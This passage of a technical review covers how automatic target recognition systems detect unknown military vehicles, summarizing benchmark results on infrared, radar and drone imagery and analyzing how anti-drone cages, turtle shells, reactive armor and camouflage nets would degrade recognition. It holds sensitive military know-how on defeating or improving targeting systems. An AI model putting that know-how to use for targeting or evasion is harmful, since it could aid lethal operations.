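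The method combines an ordinary classifier with a one-vs-all set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. Each training image updates only two of the yes-or-no classifiers, the one for the correct class and the wrong one that responds most strongly, so that the many negative examples don't dominate training. For a new image, the ordinary classifier picks a class, and the yes-or-no classifier for that class accepts or rejects it. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the three distances tested (1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 meters) and for all three combined.

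| Score | Visible, 1,000 m | Visible, 3,000 m | Visible, all | Thermal, 1,000 m | Thermal, 3,000 m | Thermal, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 96.1 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| Highest logit | 95.7 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| OpenMax | 94.7 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| Yes-or-no classifiers | 98.6 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 87.5 | 92.9 |

With all distances combined, the new method beat plain softmax by 0.2 points in visible light and 0.9 in thermal images, less than the variation between runs. At 3,000 meters, the standard deviation of its results between runs was 7 to 9 points, so the choice of withheld vehicles probably mattered more than the choice of method. The gain was larger when the researchers set a threshold and measured accuracy with "unknown" as a sixth class. By this measure, with all distances combined, the new method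 got 86.3% right in visible light and 86.4% in thermal, against 81.1% and 78.1% for softmax.

The loss with distance is about what would be expected from the camera's resolution. The thermal camera spreads a view 3.4 degrees wide over 640 pixels, so a T-72 about 2.2 meters high is roughly 24 pixels tall at 1,000 meters and 8 at 3,000. Eight pixels can show at most four line pairs, which is Johnson's average for telling a tank from a truck and well short of the 6.4 for telling one tank from another.

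In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (2024), Warner and Patel later applied the same yes-or-no classifiers to ships in satellite pictures. They found that the classifiers identified unknown images better than OpenMax did.

### The 2025 infrared test

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) used only the mid-wave infrared images from the DSIAC collection, sorted them into eleven classes, and shrank each vehicle to 32 by 32 pixels. In the main experiment they trained on seven classes: the 2S3 and D-20 howitzers, the BMP-2, the BRDM-2, the MT-LB and two classes of BTR personnel carrier. They withheld the T-72, the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft vehicle, the pickup and the sport utility vehicle.

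The system leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network. This network is trained on the same known vehicles, with no pictures of unknown ones, to output a fixed target pattern for each class. Its output tends to be weaker for objects it has not learned. The system multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the second network's score and rejects the object if the highest product is too low. AUROC was 89.7%, and accuracy on the known classes was 82.9%. Using ResNet-18, a larger network, raised accuracy to 83.8% but lowered AUROC to 82.2%, so the more accurate classifier was again worse at rejecting unknown vehicles.

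Two further experiments used a stricter division. In one, the system learned only tracked vehicles and had to reject all wheeled ones, and the other reversed these roles. The table compares the system's AUROC, in percent, with that of three existing methods. The improved softmax baseline uses the longer and more varied training recommended by Vaze and colleagues, class anchor clustering pulls each class into a tight cluster, and ARPL+CS trains partly on artificial confusing examples.

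| Known classes | Withheld classes | New method | Improved softmax baseline | Class anchor clustering | ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, sport utility vehicle | 90 | 80 | 76 | 56 |
| Tracked | Wheeled | 79 | 53 | 67 | 61 |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 87 | 80 | 53 | 45 |

The improved baseline was good at rejecting tracked vehicles when the known vehicles were wheeled, but close to chance when the two groups were swapped. An army that chose a method by its results on one division of known and unknown vehicles could therefore get poor results on another. The new method led in all three divisions, but in the last row it correctly named only 69.9% of the known vehicles, against 79.6% for class anchor clustering and 75.9% for the improved baseline.

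There is also reason to doubt the size of its lead. In the paper's separate results on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of each existing method repeats the digits of its accuracy (78.13% and 0.7813, 71.56% and 0.7156, 74.79% and 0.7479), which looks like a copying error. On thermal images from the same Army collection, Safaei and colleagues had measured 92% with plain softmax, while the improved version reached only 80% in this paper. The 2022 test used larger images and a different network, and divided the classes differently. Those choices can evidently change the result as much as a new method does.

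### Radar and MSTAR

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image by combining the echoes that a moving aircraft collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, mostly where metal corners reflect the signal straight back, with a dark shadow behind it. In the 1990s, a US program called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) used a radar from Sandia National Laboratories to record military vehicles from every direction. The standard test on these images has ten vehicle types, including the T-62, the T-72 and the BMP-2, and the radar's angle differs by only two degrees between training and test images.

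Neural networks now identify nearly every image in that test correctly, according to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024). But *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, calls the evaluation unrealistic because researchers know the training and test vehicles in advance. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) adds that high accuracy under conditions as ideal as MSTAR's does not show that the problem is solved.

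Radar researchers were withholding some vehicles from training long before neural networks became the dominant method. They call a vehicle outside the set a system is trained to recognize a confuser. *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2007) used filters that match an image against stored patterns for each vehicle, and kept all confusers and empty terrain out of both training and tuning. Tuning a threshold on the same confusers used in the test would make its measured performance look better than it is.

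*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trains a classifier on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicle types and withholds the other three for testing. It also tests the classifier on other kinds of unfamiliar radar images, including simulated ones made to match MSTAR with different backgrounds. More training images per class significantly improved the rejection of withheld vehicles but made little difference to the rejection of the other images. This may be because a classifier can recognize a different kind of image after learning its known vehicles only roughly, but must learn them in detail to tell an unknown tank from a known one.

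In all these tests, somebody has already cut the vehicle out of the scene. *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO* (Meucci, Ghio and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a YOLO detector, which has to find the targets as well as classify them, on radar images generated from MSTAR that contain both known and unknown targets. The paper develops two processing steps that run after the detector and mark some of its boxes as unknown, without requiring a new classifier. This is attractive for systems already in service, though it can't help with vehicles the detector misses.

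*Adaptive Residual Transformation* notes that a threshold for filtering out unknown targets becomes less accurate as a system meets more new ones, and may eventually stop working. AUROC cannot show this because the test contains a fixed set of unknowns. In a war where new types keep arriving, later unknowns may score quite differently from those used to choose the threshold.

One remedy in radar work is to train on confusers, which are usually armored vehicles that resemble the known ones. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) describes one way to do this, objectosphere loss, which trains the model to give confusers short feature vectors. Because confusers resemble the known vehicles, this method risks magnitude collapse.

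### The same tank with different equipment

MSTAR also provides the closest thing to a classic test on modified vehicles. Its standard data include three individual BMP-2s and three individual T-72s, each with its own serial number. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that vehicles of the same type can differ in equipment, such as the side skirts that hang over the tracks. Researchers can therefore train a model on one T-72 and test it on another.

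*Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) compares accuracy on vehicles whose serial numbers appeared in training with accuracy on vehicles whose serial numbers did not. A baseline network classified 90.5% of images correctly for the seen vehicles and 84.1% for the unseen ones. The best variant, which was also trained to keep images of one class close together, reached 96.2% and 89.8%. Accuracy improved on both groups, but the gap stayed at 6.4 points. With the best variant, errors were about 2.7 times as common on unseen vehicles (10.2% against 3.8%). Three other training rules widened the gap to between 7.7 and 8.9 points.

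This 6.4-point gap is probably near the low end of what a cage would cause, because the MSTAR tanks differ in ordinary military equipment and none had a metal frame welded over the turret. A frame would also add corners that reflect radar. But some of the gap is unrelated to equipment, since two tanks of the same model are never quite identical.

The test can also be easier than it sounds. The documentation for *AConvNet pytorch*, a public reimplementation of a radar recognition network, lists one common setup. The training set has images of one BMP-2, one BRDM-2, one BTR-70 and one T-72, and the test set has only 2,710 images of five other T-72s. The T-72 is the only tank among the four types, and two of the others are wheeled. Because every test image shows a T-72, a network that answered "T-72" whenever it was unsure would do very well.

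In *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, Bhanu and Jones (1999) looked for bright points in radar images that changed little when a T-72's turret was turned or a vehicle had a non-standard configuration. They treated a point as stable if it moved by no more than one pixel and its strength changed by about 10% or less. Enough points were stable for a system built on standard vehicles to identify the non-standard ones. In *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, they then changed the models to penalize features that different vehicles share. Matching stable points would also suit a caged tank if the cage left enough of the hull visible to the radar.

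*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still uses the variant test, alongside tests that change the radar's angle from 17 degrees to 30 or 45. In the variant test's usual form, the network always has to name a type, so the test cannot show whether a low score from the network would have warned anyone.

### Why a good AUROC says little about a caged tank

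Withholding a class from the same collection is a sound way to test whether software can detect unknown vehicles. They share the camera, terrain and weather of the known ones, so the software can't spot them by a different background. But the known vehicles in the test look almost exactly like those in training, and in MSTAR they may be the same vehicles, so the test doesn't measure how many altered T-72s the system would reject.

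A simplified example shows how much cages can worsen performance without changing the published AUROC, because the test has no caged vehicles. Suppose that the scores of known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width and that AUROC is 90%, close to the best result in the 2025 infrared test. The two averages are then 1.81 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the known vehicles as known also accepts 43% of the unknown ones. If cages move the average score of the known vehicles halfway toward that of the unknown ones, the same threshold rejects 23% of the caged vehicles instead of 5%. Lowering it until 95% of the caged vehicles pass would let through 77% of the unknown ones.

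The halfway shift is an assumption, and measuring it would take a test that includes both altered known vehicles and unknown types. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) comes closest. It starts with SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones, and adds the rest of the public MSTAR images, which include both unknown vehicles and variants of known ones. Its experiments are meant to reward more than accuracy. However, the variants are only those already in MSTAR, which differ in details such as side skirts.

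There appears to be no public test of whether open-set methods reject caged, burned-out or repainted military vehicles as unknown. Armies and manufacturers may have run such tests privately. Without published results, any claim that an open-set method will flag a caged tank as unknown, or correctly accept it as a known type, is an extrapolation from unmodified, undamaged vehicles.

Simulation could supply some of the missing images, but the simulated half of SAMPLE relies on computer models of the exact vehicles that the radar recorded. Modeling a T-72 from a museum is easy enough, but nobody can model a frame that a crew welded on last week until someone has seen it.

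### Off-the-shelf detectors on new military footage

Detectors differ because they have to find the vehicle first. Liezenga and colleagues ran theirs on STORE, a dataset that a European defense project recorded at a military site in Fontevraud, France, and a testing facility near Kongsberg, Norway. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 marked people and 5,269 marked vehicles. The military vehicles include the T-62, T-72, BMP-1, 2S1 and 2S3. Only the project's partners have access to the footage, so no public model can have trained on it, which few tests of ready-made models can guarantee.

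Liezenga and colleagues tested the YOLO models and two detectors from the newer DETR family, both as downloaded and after extra training on VisDrone, a large collection of civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for the best DETR model and one of the better YOLO models.

| Detector | Extra training | All footage | From the air | From the ground |
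|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (R101) | None | 29.3 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| RT-DETR (R101) | VisDrone | 27.3 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| YOLO11 (X) | None | 24.5 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO11 (X) | VisDrone | 16.9 | 18.8 | 10.6 |

The highest overall score in the comparison was 29.3. Civilian drone footage improved the detectors' results on views from above but worsened them at ground level. Object size made a bigger difference. Under the stricter measure that averages over required overlaps, the untouched RT-DETR scored 54.9 on large objects, 25.0 on medium ones and 7.7 on small ones. No model reached 10 on small objects seen from the air, the view a reconnaissance drone has for most of its flight.

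The results bear on unknown vehicles only indirectly. Most of these models had learned their vehicle classes from a general photo collection without tanks, so they could correctly detect a T-72 only if it looked enough like a civilian vehicle. But the score combines people with the merged vehicle class, so it can't be used to separate tanks missed because they were unfamiliar from tanks missed because they were small. The location also changed with the viewpoint, since all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway.

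Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The poor results support that, but the researchers didn't train any detector on such images, so the study doesn't measure how much doing so would help.

### Three videos from Ukraine

Alblas and colleagues tested a version of CLIP for zero-shot recognition on 289 crops of vehicles, taken from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. They report an accuracy of 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

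Pooling the results for each group in a study designed to find groups of errors automatically gives a classifier accuracy of about 78%. In the second of the three videos, however, the classifier was wrong more often than right, probably because that video has the poorest picture quality. The videos also differ in scenery and vehicles, and one has snow on the ground, so the study can't separate these influences.

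The spread in accuracy between the three videos matters more than any one of the accuracies. Crops from one video share a camera, a day and often the same vehicle, so the 289 crops are much closer to three independent observations than to 289. If the three videos are treated as a random sample, their average accuracy is 71%, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 57 points to either side, which covers everything from 14% to 100%. Accuracy on a fourth video could easily fall anywhere in the range of the first three, or below it.

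Other features of the test probably inflate the classifier's measured accuracy. The videos are public, and Alblas and colleagues note that the model may have been trained on them. Naming a vehicle's function is also easier than telling a 2S1 from a 2S3, and the test didn't require distinguishing, for example, a T-72 from a T-64. The study doesn't report how many of the vehicles had cages or nets, so it gives no separate accuracy for modified vehicles.

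To find errors automatically, the researchers had software group the images by their features, after subtracting the average features of each class, and then had a language model describe each group. Accuracy was 44% on one group of 57 crops, nearly all from the second video. The language model described this group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor picture quality, so a developer relying on the description would have known that there was a problem with those images but not what caused it.

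The groups mostly matched the videos. Even before the subtraction, the distances between images formed three clusters, one for each video, and crops of the same class did not consistently lie close together. Images of the same breed did lie close together in a comparison set of dog photographs. Alblas and colleagues suggest this is because military vehicles are rarer in web images and their surroundings vary less, so the features may mix the vehicle with its background.

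If features depend heavily on the video, a T-72 in new footage may lie far from every training image because the light or the camera is different, and a distance score would then wrongly reject it as an unknown vehicle. Testing for this would require known and unknown vehicles filmed in the same videos, and many more than three videos.

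## Cages, sheds and added armor

Roof screens first appeared on Russian tanks between June and August 2021, according to European Security & Defence's *Countering the drone threat to heavy armour* (2026), and many of the tanks that Russia massed on Ukraine's border before the full-scale invasion in February 2022 carried them. The screen is a slatted or mesh panel on posts above the turret, meant to set off or damage a warhead before it reaches the thin roof armor. Observers mocked these panels as "cope cages." By 2026 more than 20 countries had tried them or used them in combat, and in June of that year the French army showed a Leclerc tank with one, as Ruitenberg reported in *French army shows Leclerc tank with once-mocked anti-drone cage* (2026).

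A roof screen leaves a vehicle's sides open. Pilots steer first-person-view (FPV) drones by live video and can fly them under the screen at a shallow angle or through an open hatch, so crews extended the frames down the sides and rear. Russian industry has offered serially produced roof protection since at least October 2023, but workshops near the front made most of the other additions from whatever materials they had.

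The extreme form is the turtle tank, a T-62, T-72 or T-80 inside a steel shed. TWZ's *Bizarre 'Turtle Tank' Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* describes one with a mine plow in front and a crude trapezoidal frame over nearly the whole vehicle. The frame severely limited what the crew could see, where they could fire and how they could move. This tank went into action near Krasnohorivka in eastern Ukraine in early April 2024. Other outlets give different dates for the first turtle tanks. *The Turtle Tank, Russia's Giant Leap Backwards*, from UNITED24 Media, which is Ukrainian state-backed, places the first sighting in Russia's Kharkiv offensive, which began a month later. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's tanks can finally shoot through their drone armor. Ukraine noticed* (2026) lists turtle tanks under 2023.

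### Spines, wire and factory kits

In 2024 Russian workshops made "porcupine" tanks by adding thick metal spines to the shells. In 2025 they made "hedgehog" tanks by welding on thousands of short strands of unwound industrial cable, which can set off a drone before it touches the hull. Newser's *Why Soldiers Are Covering Tanks in Cages and Rubber* (2025) also mentions dangling chains. The "dandelion", a T-90 with the strands on long branching stalks, appeared in January 2026. www1.ru's *The dandelion-shaped protection for the T-90M "Proryv" tank has officially entered service* (2026) claims more than the evidence supports. Axe's *Behold The Dandelion Tank* (2026) describes a single photograph taken in a workshop and says it remains to be seen whether the tank will fight.

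Ukrainian crews copy new Russian designs within weeks, according to Euromaidan Press. They adopted hedgehog armor after the Russians did. Late in 2025, blueprints for a hinged cage, reportedly from the Omsk tank plant, circulated. The cage's front half folds back so the turret can turn through 180 degrees. A few weeks later, a tank of Ukraine's 116th Mechanized Brigade appeared with a cage fixed to the turret, so the cage and gun turn together.

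Reactive armor, which consists of boxes of explosive that detonate outward when hit, has also spread. Newer layouts cover more of the vehicle. European Security & Defence shows a T-72B3A that combines three kinds (Kontakt-1, Kontakt-5 and Relikt) with an overhead screen, netting and rubber sheets. Axe (2026), in *Behold The Explosive-Shell Russian Turtle Tank*, reported a turtle tank with 349 add-on explosive elements in November 2026.

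Russian factories were already fitting some protection to new vehicles in 2024, when Kyiv Post reported purpose-built grills on tanks and armored personnel carriers. In September 2026 the manufacturer Uralvagonzavod announced that new T-80BVMs were getting a kit that covers the vehicle on all sides (Vedomosti, *«Ростех» оснастил танки Т-80БВМ новой защитой от дронов*, 2026). The same month, according to hartpunkt's *Mehr als nur ein Drohnenabwehrkäfig* (2026), newly delivered Russian tanks carried a sweeping cage nicknamed the "Tsar Tent", and some also had Arena-M, a system that shoots at incoming munitions. The newest addition is nylon netting, which Axe reported in late November in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor* (2026).

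### The parts a camera loses

No published measurement shows how much each addition reduces a recognition system's performance. The table is inferred from the shape of the additions and the parts of a tank they cover.

| Addition | First reported | Users | Lost in a side view | Lost in a view from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof screen | 2021 | Both, Russia first | Low, flat top of the turret | Turret roof and hatches |
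| Side cage | Between 2022 and early 2024 | Both | Turret sides, sometimes part of the hull | Edges of the hull |
| Turtle shell | April 2024 | Both, Russia first | Turret, most of the hull, upper track | Almost everything |
| Spines and cable strands | 2024 and 2025 | Both use strands | Clean edges everywhere | Clean edges, roof details |
| Cage that lets the gun turn | Late 2025 | Both | Turret, but not the barrel | Turret roof |
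| Dandelion stalks | January 2026 | Russia | Little, because the structure is open | True length and width |

From the side, a roof screen leaves the most useful parts visible: the barrel, the hull, the tracks, and the road wheels, which help identify the type. But it changes the vehicle's proportions. A T-72 is about 2.2 meters high and 3.6 wide, so from the front its height is 0.61 of its width. A screen one meter above the roof raises that to 0.89 and makes the vehicle look more like a truck.

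The extra height should also make the tank easier to detect. In Johnson's formula, detection range is proportional to the target's height. For the sensor in the earlier example, an extra meter increases the range from 11 kilometers to 16, provided the screen shows up as part of the target. The added height doesn't help an observer identify the tank, because it contains none of the parts that distinguish one tank from another.

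The same roof screen interferes more with recognition from above. The road wheels are out of sight from that angle, so viewers have to identify the type from the turret roof, hatches, engine deck and gun, and the screen covers the first two. Drones view vehicles from above much of the time, so a model that recognizes caged tanks well in ground-level test photographs could still do badly in use.

A turtle shell removes most of the remaining cues from both directions. The turret can't turn fully, so the barrel points forward if it is visible at all. The vehicle's rough size is still apparent. Heat from the exhaust and running gear is probably still detectable, though the shell sits between a thermal camera and the hull. Kyiv Post also reported in 2024 that new T-90s had rubber mats over the engine louvres, which may change the heat pattern seen from above. A person watching the video can still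 use the vehicle's movement as a cue, but a detector that processes one frame at a time can't.

Size is less dependable on a dandelion tank, whose cable umbrellas extend far beyond the vehicle. The umbrellas also complicate the grading of detectors. If they reach a meter past the hull on every side, a box around the hull measures 6.9 by 3.6 meters and a box around the whole structure 8.9 by 5.6, leaving out the gun. The overlap between the two boxes (intersection over union) is 0.498, just under the 0.5 usually required to count a detection as correct. A detector that drew its box tightly around the hull would therefore be marked with both a miss and a false alarm if the test labels included the umbrellas.

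Added reactive armor covers less of a tank than a cage or shed does, but it changes the pattern of blocks that helps identify the model. According to Militarnyi's *Uralvagonzavod Delivers T-90M, T-72B3M and T-80BVM Tanks to Russian Army* (May 2026), the three tanks differ in the placement of their reactive armor and in their equipment, and all three were arriving with extra protective structures. Software that learned to tell the T-72B3M from the T-90M by the pattern of blocks on the turret would lose that clue if a crew bolted on a few dozen more or if a cage covered the blocks.

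### Why "tank" can hold when "T-72" fails

Many types of tank share the features that identify a vehicle as a tank, but identifying a T-72 depends on details. Suppose a classifier gives a caged tank 40% for T-72, 30% for T-80, 25% for T-90 and 5% for truck. If the threshold for reporting a type is 50%, it reports none. But if the software first adds the scores for the three tank types, "tank" gets 95%. Adding scores this way works only if they share a fixed total, as softmax values do. Detectors that score each class separately need their own "tank" class, or training that links the tank types to "tank".

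*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, by Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at TNO, uses 15 vehicle types in five such groups. The "battle tank" group contains the Leopard, the M1 Abrams, the T-90 and the CV90. The CV90 is an infantry fighting vehicle, so a system could correctly label a CV90 "battle tank" under the dataset's rules and still mislead an analyst who expected a heavy gun.

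Some evidence from covered vehicles, though not caged ones, suggests that telling types apart can be harder than finding the vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) collected close-up photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets and multispectral covers for *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. The vehicles generally remained clearly visible, and the main difficulty was distinguishing types that share a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. At a distance, where a tank takes up a few dozen pixels, finding it could become the harder task again.

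The coarse label is least reliable on a turtle tank, because the shell hides features that tanks have in common. *Picasso* (2017), a paper on a tool for inspecting image classifiers, reports a test on one photograph of a tank. Covering parts of the sky left the answer "tank" unchanged, while covering parts of the treads made the network far less certain. One picture and one old network prove little about modern detectors. Still, a shell that comes down over the treads hides the same cue and makes the tank look like a shed or a shipping container, and some crews have welded shipping containers on top of their tanks.

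### The cage as a cue

A system trained on recent footage will have seen many cages, and if nearly every caged vehicle in its training pictures is a tank, it may come to treat a cage as evidence of a tank. *Picasso* retells an old story, possibly a legend, about a network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks but had learned to separate cloudy days from sunny ones. A cage would be a more sensible shortcut than the weather, since a vehicle that carries one near the front is almost certainly military, and it could be quite useful for telling a tank from a combine harvester. The shortcut fails on the other vehicles that now have cages, from personnel carriers with factory-made grills to a motorcycle and sidecar that Kyiv Post pictured in 2024 with an improvised one.

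The shortcut is worse if the system also has to identify whose vehicle it is. Suppose a training set contains 100 Russian tanks, 80 of them caged, and 100 Ukrainian tanks, 10 of them caged. A caged tank in that set is Russian 89% of the time (80 of 90). If Ukrainian crews then copy the design until 80 in 100 of their tanks carry it, the true share drops to 50%. Until somebody retrained it, the software would keep favoring "Russian" for caged tanks and would mistake some Ukrainian tanks for Russian ones.

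TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* makes the opposite point about stripes, that a drone could learn to target them if only Russian trucks have them. The argument applies to any feature found on only one side's vehicles. But cages, wire and turtle shells have appeared on both sides' vehicles, and even the September 2026 factory kits are a reliable sign of a Russian tank only until Ukraine builds a similar kit or captures one of the tanks.

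### The TNO occlusion experiment

The nearest public measurement is the 2025 TNO study *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. The researchers collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle classes. They set aside 20 per class for training and tuning, and tested on the rest, roughly 540 pictures. They then covered part of each test picture with flat gray, from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5%, in five ways:

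- **Slide:** a vertical edge moves across the picture from left to right, as if the vehicle were passing behind a wall.
- **Bars:** six evenly spaced vertical bars get wider.
- **Grid:** randomly chosen cells of a grid go blank.
- **Rain:** near-vertical streaks.
- **Snow:** dots one to three pixels across.

In the results, slide, bars and grid count as contiguous, meaning they hide connected areas, while rain and snow count as dispersed. The grid is borderline, and part of the paper's text groups it with the dispersed kinds.

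Accuracy at a single level of covering says little about how a model gets worse, so the study uses the normalized area under the curve (NAUC). With accuracies A₀ to A₂₀ at the 21 levels,

NAUC = (1/A₀) · (1/20) · Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to 19. In words, it is the average accuracy over all levels divided by the accuracy on clean pictures. A value of 100% would mean that covering the picture made no difference, which is impossible here because the last level hides everything. The table gives results for all nine models without any training on the 18 classes, in percent.

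| Model | Accuracy, clean | Snow | Rain | Slide | Bars | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 34.8 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 72.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| CLIP, transformer, 32-pixel patches | 31.0 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 75.0 | 60.6 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, transformer, 16-pixel patches | 34.8 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| CLIPA, small | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| CLIPA, medium | 65.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
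| CLIPA, large | 68.5 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| PE-Core, small | 70.5 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 68.9 | 60.1 | 59.3 |
| PE-Core, medium | 81.0 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| PE-Core, large | 88.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 83.7 | 80.1 |

CLIPA and PE-Core are later versions of CLIP with better training methods and data. Covering about 80% of the picture with bars lowered the medium PE-Core model's accuracy by 21.6 points, to about 59%. Covering the same share with rain lowered it by 60.2 points, to about 21%. The researchers conclude that scattered covering does more harm than contiguous covering, which holds for most of their results. However, the CLIP transformer with 16-pixel patches did slightly worse with bars than with rain, and clearly worse with bars than with snow.

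The study's explanation is that streaks and dots damage almost every small region of the image. A convolutional network builds its features from small neighborhoods, so the damage affects it from the first layers, while a transformer compares patches across the whole picture from the start and can give more weight to the clean ones. Maps of the regions that influenced the 16-pixel CLIP transformer are consistent with this. When rain covered just 20% of the picture, part of the model's attention moved from the vehicle to the background, but with the sliding edge it stayed on whatever part of the vehicle was still visible.

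Training helped more than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers trained the small CLIPA model on 16 pictures per class, either adjusting only its last layer or adjusting the whole network. Clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 84.0% with the last layer (the abstract gives 88.0%) and to 93.3% with the whole network. NAUC for snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0% and 44.5%, which they describe as a trade-off. But NAUC divides by clean accuracy, so a model that starts higher has further to fall. Multiplying the two numbers gives the average accuracy over all levels of covering:

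| Small CLIPA model | Snow, average accuracy | Bars, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the 18 classes | 30% | 40% |
| Last layer trained | 30% | 58% |
| Whole network trained | 42% | 69% |

Training the whole network worked better than training only the last layer with both kinds of covering. Training only the last layer could lower accuracy in snow, since at 30% covering that model got 43.1% right and the untrained one 49.1%.

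The bars are too wide to represent a cage well. If the hull of a T-72, 6.9 meters long, fills 200 of the 224 pixels across a small input picture, one pixel covers about 3.5 centimeters. At 50% covering, each of the six bars is about 19 pixels wide, or 64 centimeters on the tank. Slat armor works best with gaps narrower than a grenade of about 85 millimeters, which is two or three pixels. At this scale, a mesh or slat screen and the wire on a hedgehog tank are therefore closer to the rain and snow patterns, which did the most harm. A sheet-metal shell is closer to the contiguous patterns. From further away, the slats blur into a gray haze, which none of the five patterns imitates.

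Other differences make the artificial patterns a loose guide in either case. They cover the background as well as the vehicle and can fall anywhere in the picture, while a cage always sits on the turret. The sliding edge sometimes hides the rear but not the turret, which a turtle shell never does. Gray areas added to an image cast no shadow and don't extend the vehicle's outline. Rain changes between video frames, so software could combine frames to see past it, but a cage moves with the tank. The study also tested only naming, not detection or the rejection of doubtful answers.

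### A test with real cages

No public study appears to have compared a detector's results on vehicles with and without cages. The STORE footage that Liezenga and colleagues used includes T-72s partly hidden by trees or rain, but they don't mention cages when describing it. The real test pictures that Stein and colleagues collected show nets, foliage and multispectral covers, and the bars in their study are a crude comparison for synthetic camouflage.

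An army with a few T-72s and a welding shop could close most of this gap. It would film the same tanks plain, then under a roof screen, a side cage, a shell and a coat of cable strands, from the ground and from a drone, at several distances and on the same days. Using the same tanks would remove differences between vehicles and scenes. The results should list separately how many tanks got no box, the label "tank", the right type, or a score below the rejection threshold, since a single mAP figure would combine these outcomes. Labelers would have to decide beforehand whether a box includes the cage.

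The test also needs caged vehicles that are not tanks, such as a truck and a motorcycle, to show whether the detector has learned to recognize the cage instead of the tank. An unfamiliar tank type under the same cage would show whether the score can still separate new types from known ones. Finding enough tanks is a practical difficulty. If the plain and caged tanks were different vehicles, reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% would take about 200 independent vehicles in each group. Filming each tank with and without its cage reduces the number needed, but a handful of tanks would still show only large effects.

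Synthetic images could supply the rest. Stein and colleagues used image-editing models to add nets and foliage to photographs of plain vehicles, and the same method could add a cage without changing the tank or its background. Fokkinga and colleagues rendered images from 3D models, varying the viewpoint, distance and vehicle configuration. With rendered images, researchers could measure exactly how much of the turret a cage hides. Either method would need to be checked against real caged tanks.

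The designs will keep changing during any such test. *Rostec's Uralvagonzavod Sends T-90M and T-72B3M Tanks to Russian Army* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions further changes to the protection based on crew reports. A fair evaluation would therefore train on cages known up to a certain month and test only on designs that appeared later.

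## Nets, foliage and multispectral covers

Crews add nets, branches and camouflage covers to keep a vehicle from being noticed or, if it is noticed, from being identified. Cages also change a tank's appearance, but only as a side effect of protecting it. A cover that matches its surroundings in one waveband can stand out in another, so how well it works depends on the sensor. Multispectral covers are meant to work in several wavebands at once.

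### How a cover works in each waveband

In visible light, a cover has to match the color and texture of its surroundings. Camouflage nets have strips of material in several greens and browns, which imitate the patchy light and shade of a bush. A flat tarp in the right green looks too smooth at close range. From far away the strips blur together, and only their average color matters.

Near infrared is the light just beyond red, from about 700 nanometers. Living leaves absorb most red light but reflect roughly half of the near infrared, a pattern that many green dyes don't match. Analysts often combine the two bands in a vegetation index, (N − R)/(N + R), where N and R are the shares of near-infrared and red light that a surface reflects. A leaf that reflects 50% of near infrared and 5% of red scores 0.82. A net that reflects 15% and 5% scores 0.50, although both look green. Beyond 1,000 nanometers,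 the water in leaves absorbs light at wavelengths where dry cloth does not. *Multi-dimensional camouflage against VIS-NIR hyperspectral, MIR intensity, and MIR polarization imaging* (2026) compares a purpose-built cover and a commercial camouflage cloth with vegetation from 400 to 2,500 nanometers. The purpose-built cover was about 96.9% similar to the plants, and the commercial cloth was much less similar. Freshly cut branches match living plants well, but less so as they dry.

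Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that a surface emits and reflects. The amount it emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is the share of the maximum possible radiation that it gives off at that temperature. The temperature that a camera would report is approximately

*T*ₐ⁴ = ε*T*⁴ + (1 − ε)*T*ₛ⁴,

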